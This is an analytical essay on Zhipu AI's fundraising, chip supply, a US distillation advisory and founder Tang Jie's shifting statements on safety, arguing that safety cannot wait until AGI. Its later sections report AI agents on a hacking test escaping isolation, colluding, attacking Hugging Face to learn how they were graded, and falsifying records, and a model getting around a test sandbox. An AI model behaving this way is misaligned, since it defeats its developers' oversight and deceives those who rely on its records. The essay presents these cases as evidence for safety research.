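Revenue rose 399.7% in a year. The net loss shrank by 12%, but that figure is misleading because net profit includes changes in the book value of financial instruments and the cost of paying staff in shares. Without those and similar items, the adjusted loss grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan. According to AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), Zhipu's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan over the year, while its research spending rose by about 540 million. The adjusted loss per yuan of revenue still fell, from 9.2 yuan to 2.1.

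Sales in August looked better. The API platform took in roughly 900 million yuan that month, nearly as much as the whole company did in the first half. At the first-half margin, that would leave about 220 million yuan a month for research, which cost 355 million a month in the first half. Zhipu could close the gap fairly soon if sales kept growing and research spending stayed flat, but it raised the money to spend more on research.

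How long the $5 billion will last depends on the assumed rate of spending. The proceeds after costs are HK$39.3 billion, or about 33.6 billion yuan. Zhipu made an operating loss of 2.15 billion yuan in the first half, or about 358 million yuan a month. At that rate, the money would last 94 months, or nearly eight years. The table compares this rate with three others.

| Rate of spending | Per month | How long the money lasts |
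|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | HK$0.42 billion | 94 months |
| Use of the listing money, January to June | HK$0.81 billion | 49 months |
| Zhipu's timetable for the September money | HK$1.8 billion | 21 months |
| Use of the July money, July and August | HK$6.8 billion | 6 months |

The listing figure is based on the HK$4.59 billion that Zhipu had used by 30 June. Even then, Zhipu was using cash at about twice the rate of its operating loss. A company that buys equipment or pays in advance for computing spends the cash at once but records the cost over later periods, and loan repayments use cash but never count as a loss.

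Eight years is therefore far too long an estimate, and six months is probably too short, since some of the July and August spending was likely one-off. A reasonable guess is that the money will last one to two years. Zhipu also intends to spend the rest of the July money by the end of 2027. Together with the September money, that implies spending about HK$3.1 billion a month, more than seven times the monthly operating loss in the first half. The estimate leaves out the bond repayment due in September 2027, which could take $3 billion of the total.

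The annualised revenue of Anthropic, one of Zhipu's American competitors, passed $47 billion in June 2026, according to 虎嗅网. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the $5 billion that Zhipu raised in less than six weeks. Anthropic can spend this money from customers, while Zhipu can approach the same level of spending only by raising more from investors.

### Chinese chips

Zhipu needs more than money to buy the best hardware. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by American export rules, including Nvidia's AI chips. Zhipu has since built a data centre that runs on Chinese-made chips. Dina considers this an expensive way to grow compared with buying from Nvidia, the market leader.

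Zhipu told 第一财经 that it runs its models cheaply on about 100,000 Chinese chips. Xiao Lei, the board secretary, said in August that the question was now whether Chinese chips made economic sense, no longer whether they could do the job. Xiao also warned against simply adding up chips, saying that what matters is how many a company has installed, can schedule reliably and can keep running for long periods. Zhipu says it uses its own clusters, rented computing and purchased services, and it has cut the cost of each token while moving more of its work to Chinese chips. It has not published a comparison with Nvidia's chips on the same work, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving came from the hardware and how much from better software.

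The figure of 100,000 chips also refers to inference, or running finished models for customers. Inference is easier than training because a company can divide customers' requests among many small groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, so a slow connection or a broken chip can hold up all the others. Zhipu says it also has computing power for training, but has not said how much of it uses Chinese chips. Training on Chinese chips involves the engineering costs in the filing, because engineers have to rewrite and tune the basic software for each new type of chip.

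Self-training would make the shortage worse. If Zhipu trained a model on 100,000 long tasks, with 64 attempts at each task and a million tokens per attempt, the model would have to generate 6.4 trillion tokens. Tang says Chinese developers train their models on about 30 to 50 trillion tokens in total. But reading existing text takes less computing time per token than generating it, because a model can process a whole passage at once but must write one token at a time.

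Investors had complained that Zhipu improved its models only through post-training and kept them relatively small. Tang replied in August that adding parameters brings limited gains when computing power is limited, and that Zhipu had chosen to put its resources elsewhere for now. In the July letter, Tang wrote that leading companies abroad were preparing clusters of one or even two million chips, and guessed that these were for models that train themselves. If so, Zhipu is attempting the same thing with perhaps a tenth as many chips, most of which are probably weaker. The filing's remark about favourable supply may be true of what Zhipu can buy or rent in China, but that supply doesn't close the gap with the companies abroad.

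### The American advisory

On 8 September, three days before Zhipu launched the deal, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named it in a joint advisory along with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun. The agencies alleged that the six companies had been copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale since late 2024, as Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

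In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers everywhere distill their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. The agencies objected to Chinese companies taking abilities from American models without permission.

They accused Zhipu of having extracted billions of tokens in mid-2026 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to 刘 (2026), in *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击*. Across the six companies, they described requests sent through resellers and cloud services to get around regional blocks, and subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers.

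刘, who calls the advisory political suppression, objects that the agencies published no evidence that others could check. The objection is fair, though the article is openly partisan. It matters more for Zhipu than for some of the other companies, because Anthropic's own detailed complaint in February, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, was against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax but not Zhipu. The public case against Zhipu therefore depends mainly on the agencies' own claims.

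Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show how much Zhipu gained. A few billion tokens would be about 0.01% of the data used to train a large model from scratch. They could still be valuable in post-training, which needs far fewer examples and where good examples of reasoning are scarce. GLM-5.3 came out in August and got all its improvement from post-training, so the timing fits the accusation but doesn't confirm it.

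Investors bought despite the advisory, although it may have affected the price. Zhipu's shares fell by a third between 31 August and 11 September, from HK$1,195 to HK$793, and the advisory came out towards the end of that period.

It imposed no penalty on Zhipu either. The agencies mainly urged American developers to protect their models better. If those developers succeed, Chinese companies that rely on distillation will need another source of training material, which would make self-training more valuable to them.

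The US government could also target Zhipu's sales. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, with an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The report found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and recommended penalizing "illicit extraction" and finding out where the models are running. American customers might then have to stop using Zhipu's API, though any GLM weights they had downloaded would keep working.

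## What Tang Jie has said about safety

Tang's remarks on safety in the second half of 2026 are hard to reconcile. In a July letter to staff, he said safety was the part of Zhipu's research plan he most wanted to stress. In September he reportedly argued that it is a lower priority until someone reaches AGI. By early November he was warning that AI which improves itself creates new risks for human oversight. The July letter is by far the best documented of the three, because the Chinese technology outlet 36氪 published the full text the same day.

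### The July letter

In TechNode's translation, Tang called the four aims of his two-year plan "engines" and named the fourth "extreme safety governance". He wrote in the letter that he most wanted to emphasise this aim, and that safety constraints must grow firmer as capability grows.

Tang wrote that Zhipu would do this by building safety into its models rather than attaching "patches" from outside. It would write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's "value function" as basic axioms. In machine learning, a value function estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, but Tang seems to use the term loosely, for whatever training teaches a model to prefer. An outside patch might be a filter that blocks malware after the model has written it. Tang's approach would train the model to refuse to write it. A company that relied on training alone would lose the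 protection a filter provides when training fails.

Tang also promised that Zhipu would take part in international AI governance and guard against misuse. He denied that the urgency was exaggerated, pointing out that a leading foreign developer had delayed the full release of its best model because of the risks. He concluded that work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "must advance in step" with research on keeping it aligned with human aims.

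Tang then wrote that once a technology is powerful enough to change the course of civilisation, safety is "no longer an accessory" and becomes a condition for the technology to survive and for society to permit its use. He didn't say whether today's models have reached that point. If they haven't, his statement is consistent with treating safety as an accessory for now, which makes it the most important sentence for interpreting the September argument.

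### The interpretability promise

The letter's one large commitment on safety was to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Suppose a model reviews a program and reports no security flaws. Its answer alone cannot show whether it missed a flaw or noticed one and didn't report it. Researchers could record the model's internal activity as it reads many programs with and without flaws, and look for a pattern that appears only when there is a flaw. They could then check whether that pattern was active during the review. If suppressing the pattern changes the model's answers, that is evidence that the pattern helps produce them.

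This work is slow because a large model contains a huge number of such patterns, and a single artificial neuron can be part of many of them. It would be especially useful for self-training, where people review only a sample of the data.

Tang promised resources on the scale of 百亿 (ten billion). He gave no currency and no separate deadline, although the plan as a whole covers two years. Ten billion yuan would be about $1.5 billion, and ten billion Hong Kong dollars about $1.3 billion. Yuan is more likely, since Zhipu keeps its accounts in yuan.

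Either sum looks very large beside Zhipu's budget. Ten billion yuan over two years is 5 billion a year, which is more than Zhipu was spending on all its research even in the first half of 2026. The 10 billion would also take about two-thirds of the money from the July placement that Zhipu had set aside for research. Zhipu is very unlikely to have meant to spend that much on interpretability alone while also paying for work on long tasks, agents and self-training.

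The promise may be less dramatic than it sounds. "Resources" could include computing power and staff that also serve other projects, or spending over more than two years. Or Tang may have chosen a round number to convey ambition. The promise has no currency, deadline or definition of what counts, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Zhipu had kept it.

### Safety through openness

In the same letter, Tang argued that real safety comes from many people building, sharing and supervising the technology in the open, not from closed technology and barriers. He offered the release of GLM-5.2 as proof that Zhipu meant it. He also wrote that a few rules should not be able to take frontier AI away at any moment. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US order.

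The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* gives two reasons for this view. The first is that many independent people can find flaws in a system faster than a small team inside one company. The second is that attackers will get hold of capable models whatever the rules are, so restrictions mostly hurt defenders. One hundred cybersecurity experts made that argument in an open letter when Washington restricted a frontier model.

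In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The open-weight model helped the defenders in this case, but we can learn little from it about how much the same model helps attackers, because attackers don't report their successes.

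The usual objection is that a developer cannot recall or repair a downloaded model, and that anyone with the weights and a modest budget can remove its safeguards. The Next Web considers both risks real and finds no clear evidence of which is greater. It also notes that Zhipu benefits commercially from openness, since its models spread worldwide because they were free.

A weakness in the claim about supervision is that nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights and spot a mistake, as programmers can with open source code. That is why Tang called models black boxes and promised to spend so much on explaining them. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers join that work, but until it succeeds, outsiders can test an open model far more easily than they can understand it.

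### The September argument

In September, the month of the $5 billion fundraising, Tang reportedly argued that safety is a lower-order concern before AGI. This is a paraphrase, and it is unclear who first reported it, what the original Chinese was, on what occasion Tang said it, or what reasons he gave. The date is also unclear, so he may have made the argument before or after Zhipu launched its share and bond sales on 11 September. The paraphrase therefore deserves much less weight than the July letter.

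The missing Chinese matters because "lower-order" could translate several expressions:

| Possible Chinese | Meaning | What Tang would be arguing |
|---|---|---|
| 次要 | Secondary | Safety matters less than capability for now |
| 靠后 | Further back in the queue | Safety work should come later |
| 低层次 | At a lower level | Safety ranks low in some hierarchy of aims |
| 底层 | The bottom layer | Safety is the foundation for everything else |

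The last possibility would almost reverse the meaning, but "less important for now" or "later" is more likely. Chinese technology writers often use 底层 for whatever a system rests on, as Tang did in July when he called ethics and law the "bottom-layer" axioms of a model. A careless translator could turn this into "lower-level". But the reported argument applies only until AGI, and if Tang had meant that safety was a foundation, it would still be one after that.

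Those two meanings would lead to different decisions. A company that considers safety secondary might give it a small budget every year, while one that thinks safety comes later might spend almost nothing now and a great deal once AGI is close.

The Chinese word for safety, 安全, is ambiguous too. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that it also means "security". The word can refer to a model escaping human control, to hackers, or to threats to the Communist Party's rule. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI and 安全 that began with political security and the use of fake video to stir up unrest.

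If the paraphrase is accurate, Tang was probably talking about more distant dangers, such as AI that people can no longer control. He can hardly have meant that all safety work should wait. According to Lee, Chinese developers worry most about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, because a violation could endanger their business. The Straits Times reported that guidelines issued in May by China's internet regulator and other agencies also require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour. Zhipu sells agents, so it has to do this work whatever Tang thinks about AGI.

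Those dangers were the subject of a public dispute that month. Anthropic researchers had warned that powerful AI could escape control and even cause human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that developers coordinate to slow down. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a Cold War tactic. If Tang was replying to the American calls for a slowdown, his argument was close to his government's position.

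In July Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", and he repeated the point in Washington in September. China's internet regulator first described a future loss of control in its safety framework of September 2024. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Chinese officials were thus rejecting a slowdown while planning for some of the same risks. Tang could have agreed with them about the slowdown and still considered safety important.

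### The November remarks

*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2 November 2026) reported that Tang had identified recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI. Tang argued that systems that can improve their own development could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight.

The first part was familiar because Zhipu had already described its self-training plan as recursive self-improvement. The warning about oversight went further than Tang's account of self-training in July, when he relied on a secure sandbox and presented freedom from the limits of human engineers as an advantage. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox that the British AI Security Institute was using for tests, which showed that sandboxes can fail.

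Other Chinese developers were discussing the subject openly by then. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of the Chinese debate, quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". On 16 November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Tang's warning appeared two weeks earlier, so he was not simply repeating it.

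### Did Tang change his mind?

The three statements suggest that Tang took safety seriously in July, played it down in September and worried about it again in November. Zhipu's spending plans fit the change between July and September, because safety appeared in the July plan but not in press accounts of the September one. By September, Zhipu was also under more pressure from its investors and rivals.

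But to have changed his mind, Tang would have had to reverse himself twice in four months, and neither reported remark explains why. Zhipu also delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August for a safety evaluation, which would be odd shortly before deciding that safety can wait. The argument that he changed his mind therefore depends almost entirely on a September statement whose wording is unknown.

### Was Tang addressing different audiences?

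There is better evidence that Tang wrote the July letter partly for outsiders. The press called it an internal letter, but Tang addressed it to "partners who care about the future of AI" as well as to every Zhipu employee. It also appeared in the same week as the share placement and the end of the lock-up. AI商业评论, in *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (2026), read it as a message to the capital market, as did 虎嗅网.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had published a similar letter the day before. Yan promised to take no salary until AGI is achieved and to give long-serving staff shares worth 4% of the company, according to 每日经济新闻's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (2026). Both companies needed to reassure shareholders that week.

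A promise of extreme safety governance could reassure regulators, who would welcome the references to national law and strategy, and foreign customers, who might trust a model more if its maker could explain the model's decisions. A speaker at a technical meeting in September might have had more reason to stress capability.

The openness passage is harder to explain as only an attempt to please the government. Reuters had just reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models, so Tang took some political risk by writing that frontier AI should remain open to everyone. The passage suited Zhipu's customers and developers, but the risk makes it more likely that he believed it.

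Tang may have chosen his emphasis to suit each audience, but nobody can test this explanation for his September and November remarks without knowing whom he was addressing. Even if he did tailor his emphasis, he may have believed everything he said.

### Or does Tang think safety matters more later?

Tang may also have believed throughout that safety should receive more attention as AI becomes more capable and should come first only when AI is close to surpassing people. The July letter supports this reading. Tang wrote that constraints should tighten as capability grows, tied alignment research to superintelligence, and described safety as more than an accessory once a technology can change civilisation. He expected AI to develop self-awareness, and later perhaps consciousness, only after it had mastered long tasks, autonomous agents and self-training. 字母榜 read the plan similarly, saying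 that Zhipu added the safety engine because people must restrain AI as it surpasses human intelligence.

Other Chinese developers may think along these lines. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said they believe American companies are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can build on the results. A company that expects to use other companies' solutions has less reason to fund its own early. But Chorzempa was describing the industry, and Tang's promise to spend ten billion on interpretability suggests that he does not intend to rely on American work alone.

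jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That would explain why some of them see little danger before AGI, but it is a poor description of Tang, who discussed superintelligence at length in July. He cited a Google DeepMind report on how it could emerge even if no single model ever exceeded human ability. If the number of AGI systems grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million of them after five years, and together they would amount to a superintelligence. On that forecast, a company that waited for AGI before making safety a priority would have about five years to finish the work.

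Tang's definition of AGI might leave even less time for safety work. It requires a system to match the combined intelligence of humanity and to produce discoveries as original as the theory of relativity. Many researchers would call that superintelligence. Someone who put off safety until AGI as ordinarily defined could still begin before AI surpassed the best human experts, but under Tang's definition AI would have surpassed them by the time safety became a higher priority.

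Tang's July and September remarks both fit a mild version of this view, in which safety deserves a large research budget now but ranks below capability until AGI is near. His November remarks are harder to reconcile with it, because he described self-improvement as a route to AGI, so its risks to oversight would appear before AGI is reached.

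## Can safety wait until AGI?

Nobody has published Tang's reasons for the September argument, so testing it means first rebuilding it. Five premises together would support putting capability ahead of safety until someone reaches AGI:

1. Catastrophic harm requires AGI.
2. Ordinary engineering can deal with the risks of today's systems.
3. Safety work on weaker models carries over poorly to stronger ones.
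4. A company that is behind its rivals gains little by slowing down.
5. People will notice AGI in time to act.

Only the first is based on what Tang has published. In July he wrote that safety stops being an accessory once a technology can change the course of civilisation, which suggests that he expects the gravest dangers to come late. The other four are additions meant to make the argument as strong as possible. Two of them fit poorly with what Tang has said. He promised ten billion for research into how models work, which would make little sense if the findings soon went out of date, and he criticised safety "patches", which are much of what ordinary engineering offers.

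Waiting would do little harm if AI cannot be very dangerous before AGI and engineers can handle the lesser risks. Acting now would also achieve little if early safety research soon goes out of date and a trailing company cannot change the course of the race. Even then, the company would have to recognise AGI when it comes in order to switch its priorities at the right moment.

### Harm before AGI

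The best-documented evidence against the first premise is the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and shared a message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, carried out the investigation. In about five days the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

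Many of the agents had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading program worked, though *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), an early account, described the aim as stealing the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also joined the attack after recognising, in their written reasoning, that it went beyond what OpenAI had asked them to do.

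A defender of the premise can reply that this was not a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive agrees that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage (Amodei, 2026). But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast may be wrong about the date or the scale.

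Still, his scenario doesn't require AGI. The agents would need to be very good at hacking and at working together, but they could be poor at law, medicine or running a business. Current models are uneven in this way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the group's general index of capability, met the standard it expects of an employee. Yet the July agents had carried out a large, coordinated attack months earlier.

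Misuse requires even less capability from a model, because a person with a harmful plan can supply the judgement the model lacks. The model only has to be good at one dangerous thing, such as finding security flaws. Zhipu has said that GLM-5.3 is as good at that as Mythos 5, which the US government restricted in June.

Some Chinese scientists long ago stopped believing that AI becomes dangerous only when it reaches human level. Zhang Bo, who helped to found the field in China and heads Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence. Instead, Zhang said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which translates the speech, notes that Zhang is also chief scientist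 of a company that sells AI security products. Zhang was thinking then of unreliable neural networks and fraud with fake video, and dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons.

The premise would be true by definition if AGI meant any AI that can cause a catastrophe, but a company could then no longer use it to judge how long it can wait.

### What ordinary engineering can fix

Some of the faults behind the July incident were mundane. The agents communicated through an internal service for installing software, which was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. The test included impossible tasks. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Engineers know how to separate users, check test questions and watch network traffic, which gives the second premise some support.

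But closing one channel doesn't change the behaviour that led the agents to look for it. An agent whose training rewards passing grades may well look for another. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

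Engineers also rely on accurate records of what a system did. The July agents extensively researched how to falsify their records, because they wrongly believed the grading program would read them. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity, so the exact figures deserve some caution. OpenAI could redact the published account, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Zhipu would have the same difficulty reviewing the round-the-clock teams of agents it plans to build, since no staff could read everything the agents did.

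Using this premise to postpone safety is also a problem, because isolating, testing and monitoring agents is safety work. If this ordinary engineering keeps today's systems safe, a company has to do it today.

### Does early safety work carry over?

Amodei partly accepts the third premise. He writes that a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

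So the disagreement is partly about timing, and the July incident supports Amodei's position. In it, agents colluded, tried to cheat their grader and falsified records. In 2023 researchers mostly had to imagine such behaviour in advanced systems, but now they can look for it in transcripts, change the training and see whether it goes away.

It is still reasonable to worry that safety work won't carry over, because a remedy may work on one generation of models and fail on the next. For example, a model that can tell when it is being tested might pass tests that exposed its predecessor's faults. Logogram notes that mechanistic interpretability and "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check, are still research goals more than mature techniques. Some of the money spent on them now will probably be wasted. But the field has a lot left to do, and starting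 later would leave less time to do it.

Zhipu's plans make it even harder to accept that safety can wait until AGI. The company intends its GLM models to help train their successors, so a fault in a current model could pass to the next. Finding it early would protect both.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of safety against capability would be a line at 45 degrees. If a company left safety until AGI, its line would run almost flat and then have to rise almost vertically. The law is more a slogan than a measurement, since nobody has a common unit for the two axes, but it captures the practical point that a company that has spent years building expertise in capability cannot quickly acquire expertise in safety.

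### What a follower gains by slowing down

Zhipu has good reason to think it would gain little by slowing down alone. Its shares lost 28.5% on the day Moonshot released a stronger model. If Zhipu stopped training for six months, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the American developers would carry on, and the world would hardly be safer. Nolan reports that American experts make the same point about their own companies. They think no developer can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals.

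The same reasoning applies between countries. Thompson often hears Americans argue that the United States must slow down but can't, because it could only do so if China did too, and China won't. A Chinese developer could make the same argument with the countries swapped, and each side would then cite the other's refusal as the reason for its own. Both might be right about what they could achieve alone and still end up in a race that neither wanted.

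But this premise is about slowing down, whereas Tang's reported argument is about the priority of safety. A company can do much more safety work without stopping development. If Zhipu moved a tenth of the research money it raised in September to safety, that would provide about HK$2.35 billion ($300 million) and leave the rest for building models. Zhipu would develop models somewhat more slowly, but it would hardly lose its place in the market.

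A follower also affects the risk through what it publishes.

### Why an open-weight release is final

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can correct mistakes. If it discovers six months after release that the model gives useful help with some kind of attack, it can retrain the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the corrected version with the next request. It can also close an attacker's account or withdraw the model.

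None of this works with downloaded weights, because the copies are on other people's machines with no link back to the developer. Releasing a new version doesn't delete the old one, and GLM-5.2's licence also lets anyone pass copies on.

Ordinary open-source software has the same limitation, but fixes for it work fairly well because a security flaw usually endangers the person running the program, who then has a reason to update. A missing safeguard in a language model usually endangers other people, and someone who wants the model's help with an attack has a reason to keep the old copy.

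Old weights can become more dangerous too, because people may train them further, run them on cheaper chips or connect them to better agent software. The developer therefore has to judge before release what the model might later do in other people's hands. A company like Zhipu has to do this safety work before every release, however far away AGI is.

Zhipu could reply that its rivals publish comparable models, so an attacker would download Kimi K3 instead. This is a fair point about any single release, but it is weaker when a release makes a new ability freely available for the first time. Every open-weight developer could also use the same excuse.

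### Would anyone notice in time?

Evidence from November suggests that progress has sped up sharply by at least one measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

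In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If loss is a natural logarithm, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

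This doesn't mean that the models became seven times more intelligent, or that they were improving themselves. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the jump to OpenAI solving a problem in about March 2026 that had hampered its training of bigger base models for two years. OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that was already available. If gw is right, the jump may not continue.

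Epoch AI has more direct evidence that AI could not yet replace human researchers in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. This was only one technique, and models may do better on others. But the result is discouraging for anyone who expects self-training to take over soon, as Zhipu does in its plan.

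The two findings are compatible, because AI can speed up human researchers, and a company can make large gains from more computing power, before any model can do original research alone. Other measures are also mixed. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, an index based on the programming test WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests the test's format may be responsible, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

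Even gw's explanation is a problem for a company that plans to wait. The loss figures showed slow, steady progress for about three years, and then two years of delayed improvements arrived within months. Anyone who had planned around the earlier trend would have had little warning of the jump.

A company that waits for AGI needs a way to recognise it, but researchers have no agreed test. Models would already count as AGI if the test were a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they still fall short of Epoch AI's employee standard. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

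Measuring capability by pretraining loss avoids arguments about which tasks to include, but it misses important gains from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to Pachocki and noted that they do not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so their pretraining loss would be the same, although GLM-5.3 does far better on long programming tasks.

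A written threshold can also fail when a company has to apply it, because the company that decides whether it has crossed the threshold is usually the one that would lose money by saying yes. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan reported in late July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

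Tang's definition of AGI would be particularly hard to apply in time. It requires discoveries as original as the theory of relativity, which can take years to recognise. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers did not confirm its prediction of how the Sun bends starlight until 1919.

Pachocki's proposal avoids the need to identify AGI. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing the limits on loss but wants to work on shared measures. The proposal would put into practice Tang's July statement that constraints should tighten as capability grows.

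### When the work has to begin

If a safeguard takes 18 months to develop, a company must start at least 18 months before AGI arrives to have it ready by then. The table shows what this means for three possible arrival dates. The last two columns show how long AGI would exist without the safeguard.

| AGI arrives in | Latest time to start | Unprotected time if work starts today | Unprotected time if work starts at AGI |
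|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months ago | 6 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 6 months from now | None | 18 months |
| 48 months | 30 months from now | None | 18 months |

Extra time before AGI helps a company only if it uses that time for safety work. If it starts only when AGI arrives, it will be unprotected for 18 months, whether AGI is one year away or four.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. If the three dates are equally likely, starting safety work today leaves an average of 2 unprotected months, starting in six months leaves 4, starting in a year leaves 8, and waiting for AGI leaves 18. A company could safely wait two and a half years to start if AGI were four years away, but it would need to be very sure of that forecast.

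The example doesn't assume that AGI is near, that it will be catastrophic or that anyone should slow down. But the 18-month estimate for the safeguard may be wrong, since research rarely finishes on schedule. If the safeguard took 36 months, a company expecting AGI in 24 months should have started work on it a year ago.

It also assumes that people can do all the work on weaker models. If they could do only the first 12 months of that work before AGI, starting early enough would still cut the unprotected time from 18 months to 6.

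The case for early work is strongest if AGI would not speed up the research. If AGI could finish the safeguard in 3 months instead of 18, waiting would look much better. But the company would then be relying on a system that lacks the safeguard to build the safeguard, and would first have to develop a way to check the result.

Slowing capability research has the same effect as a later arrival date. If AGI would otherwise come in 12 months, a one-year delay would leave time to finish the safeguard 6 months before AGI arrives.

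### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, the day after Zhipu launched its share and bond sales. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He said he changed his mind partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors.

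He proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

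Some of its author's competitors supported the essay. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would take similar steps. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

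Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public. Chinese analysts went further in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. They saw the calls as an attempt to protect market dominance by companies that were still expanding their computing power and launching new models.

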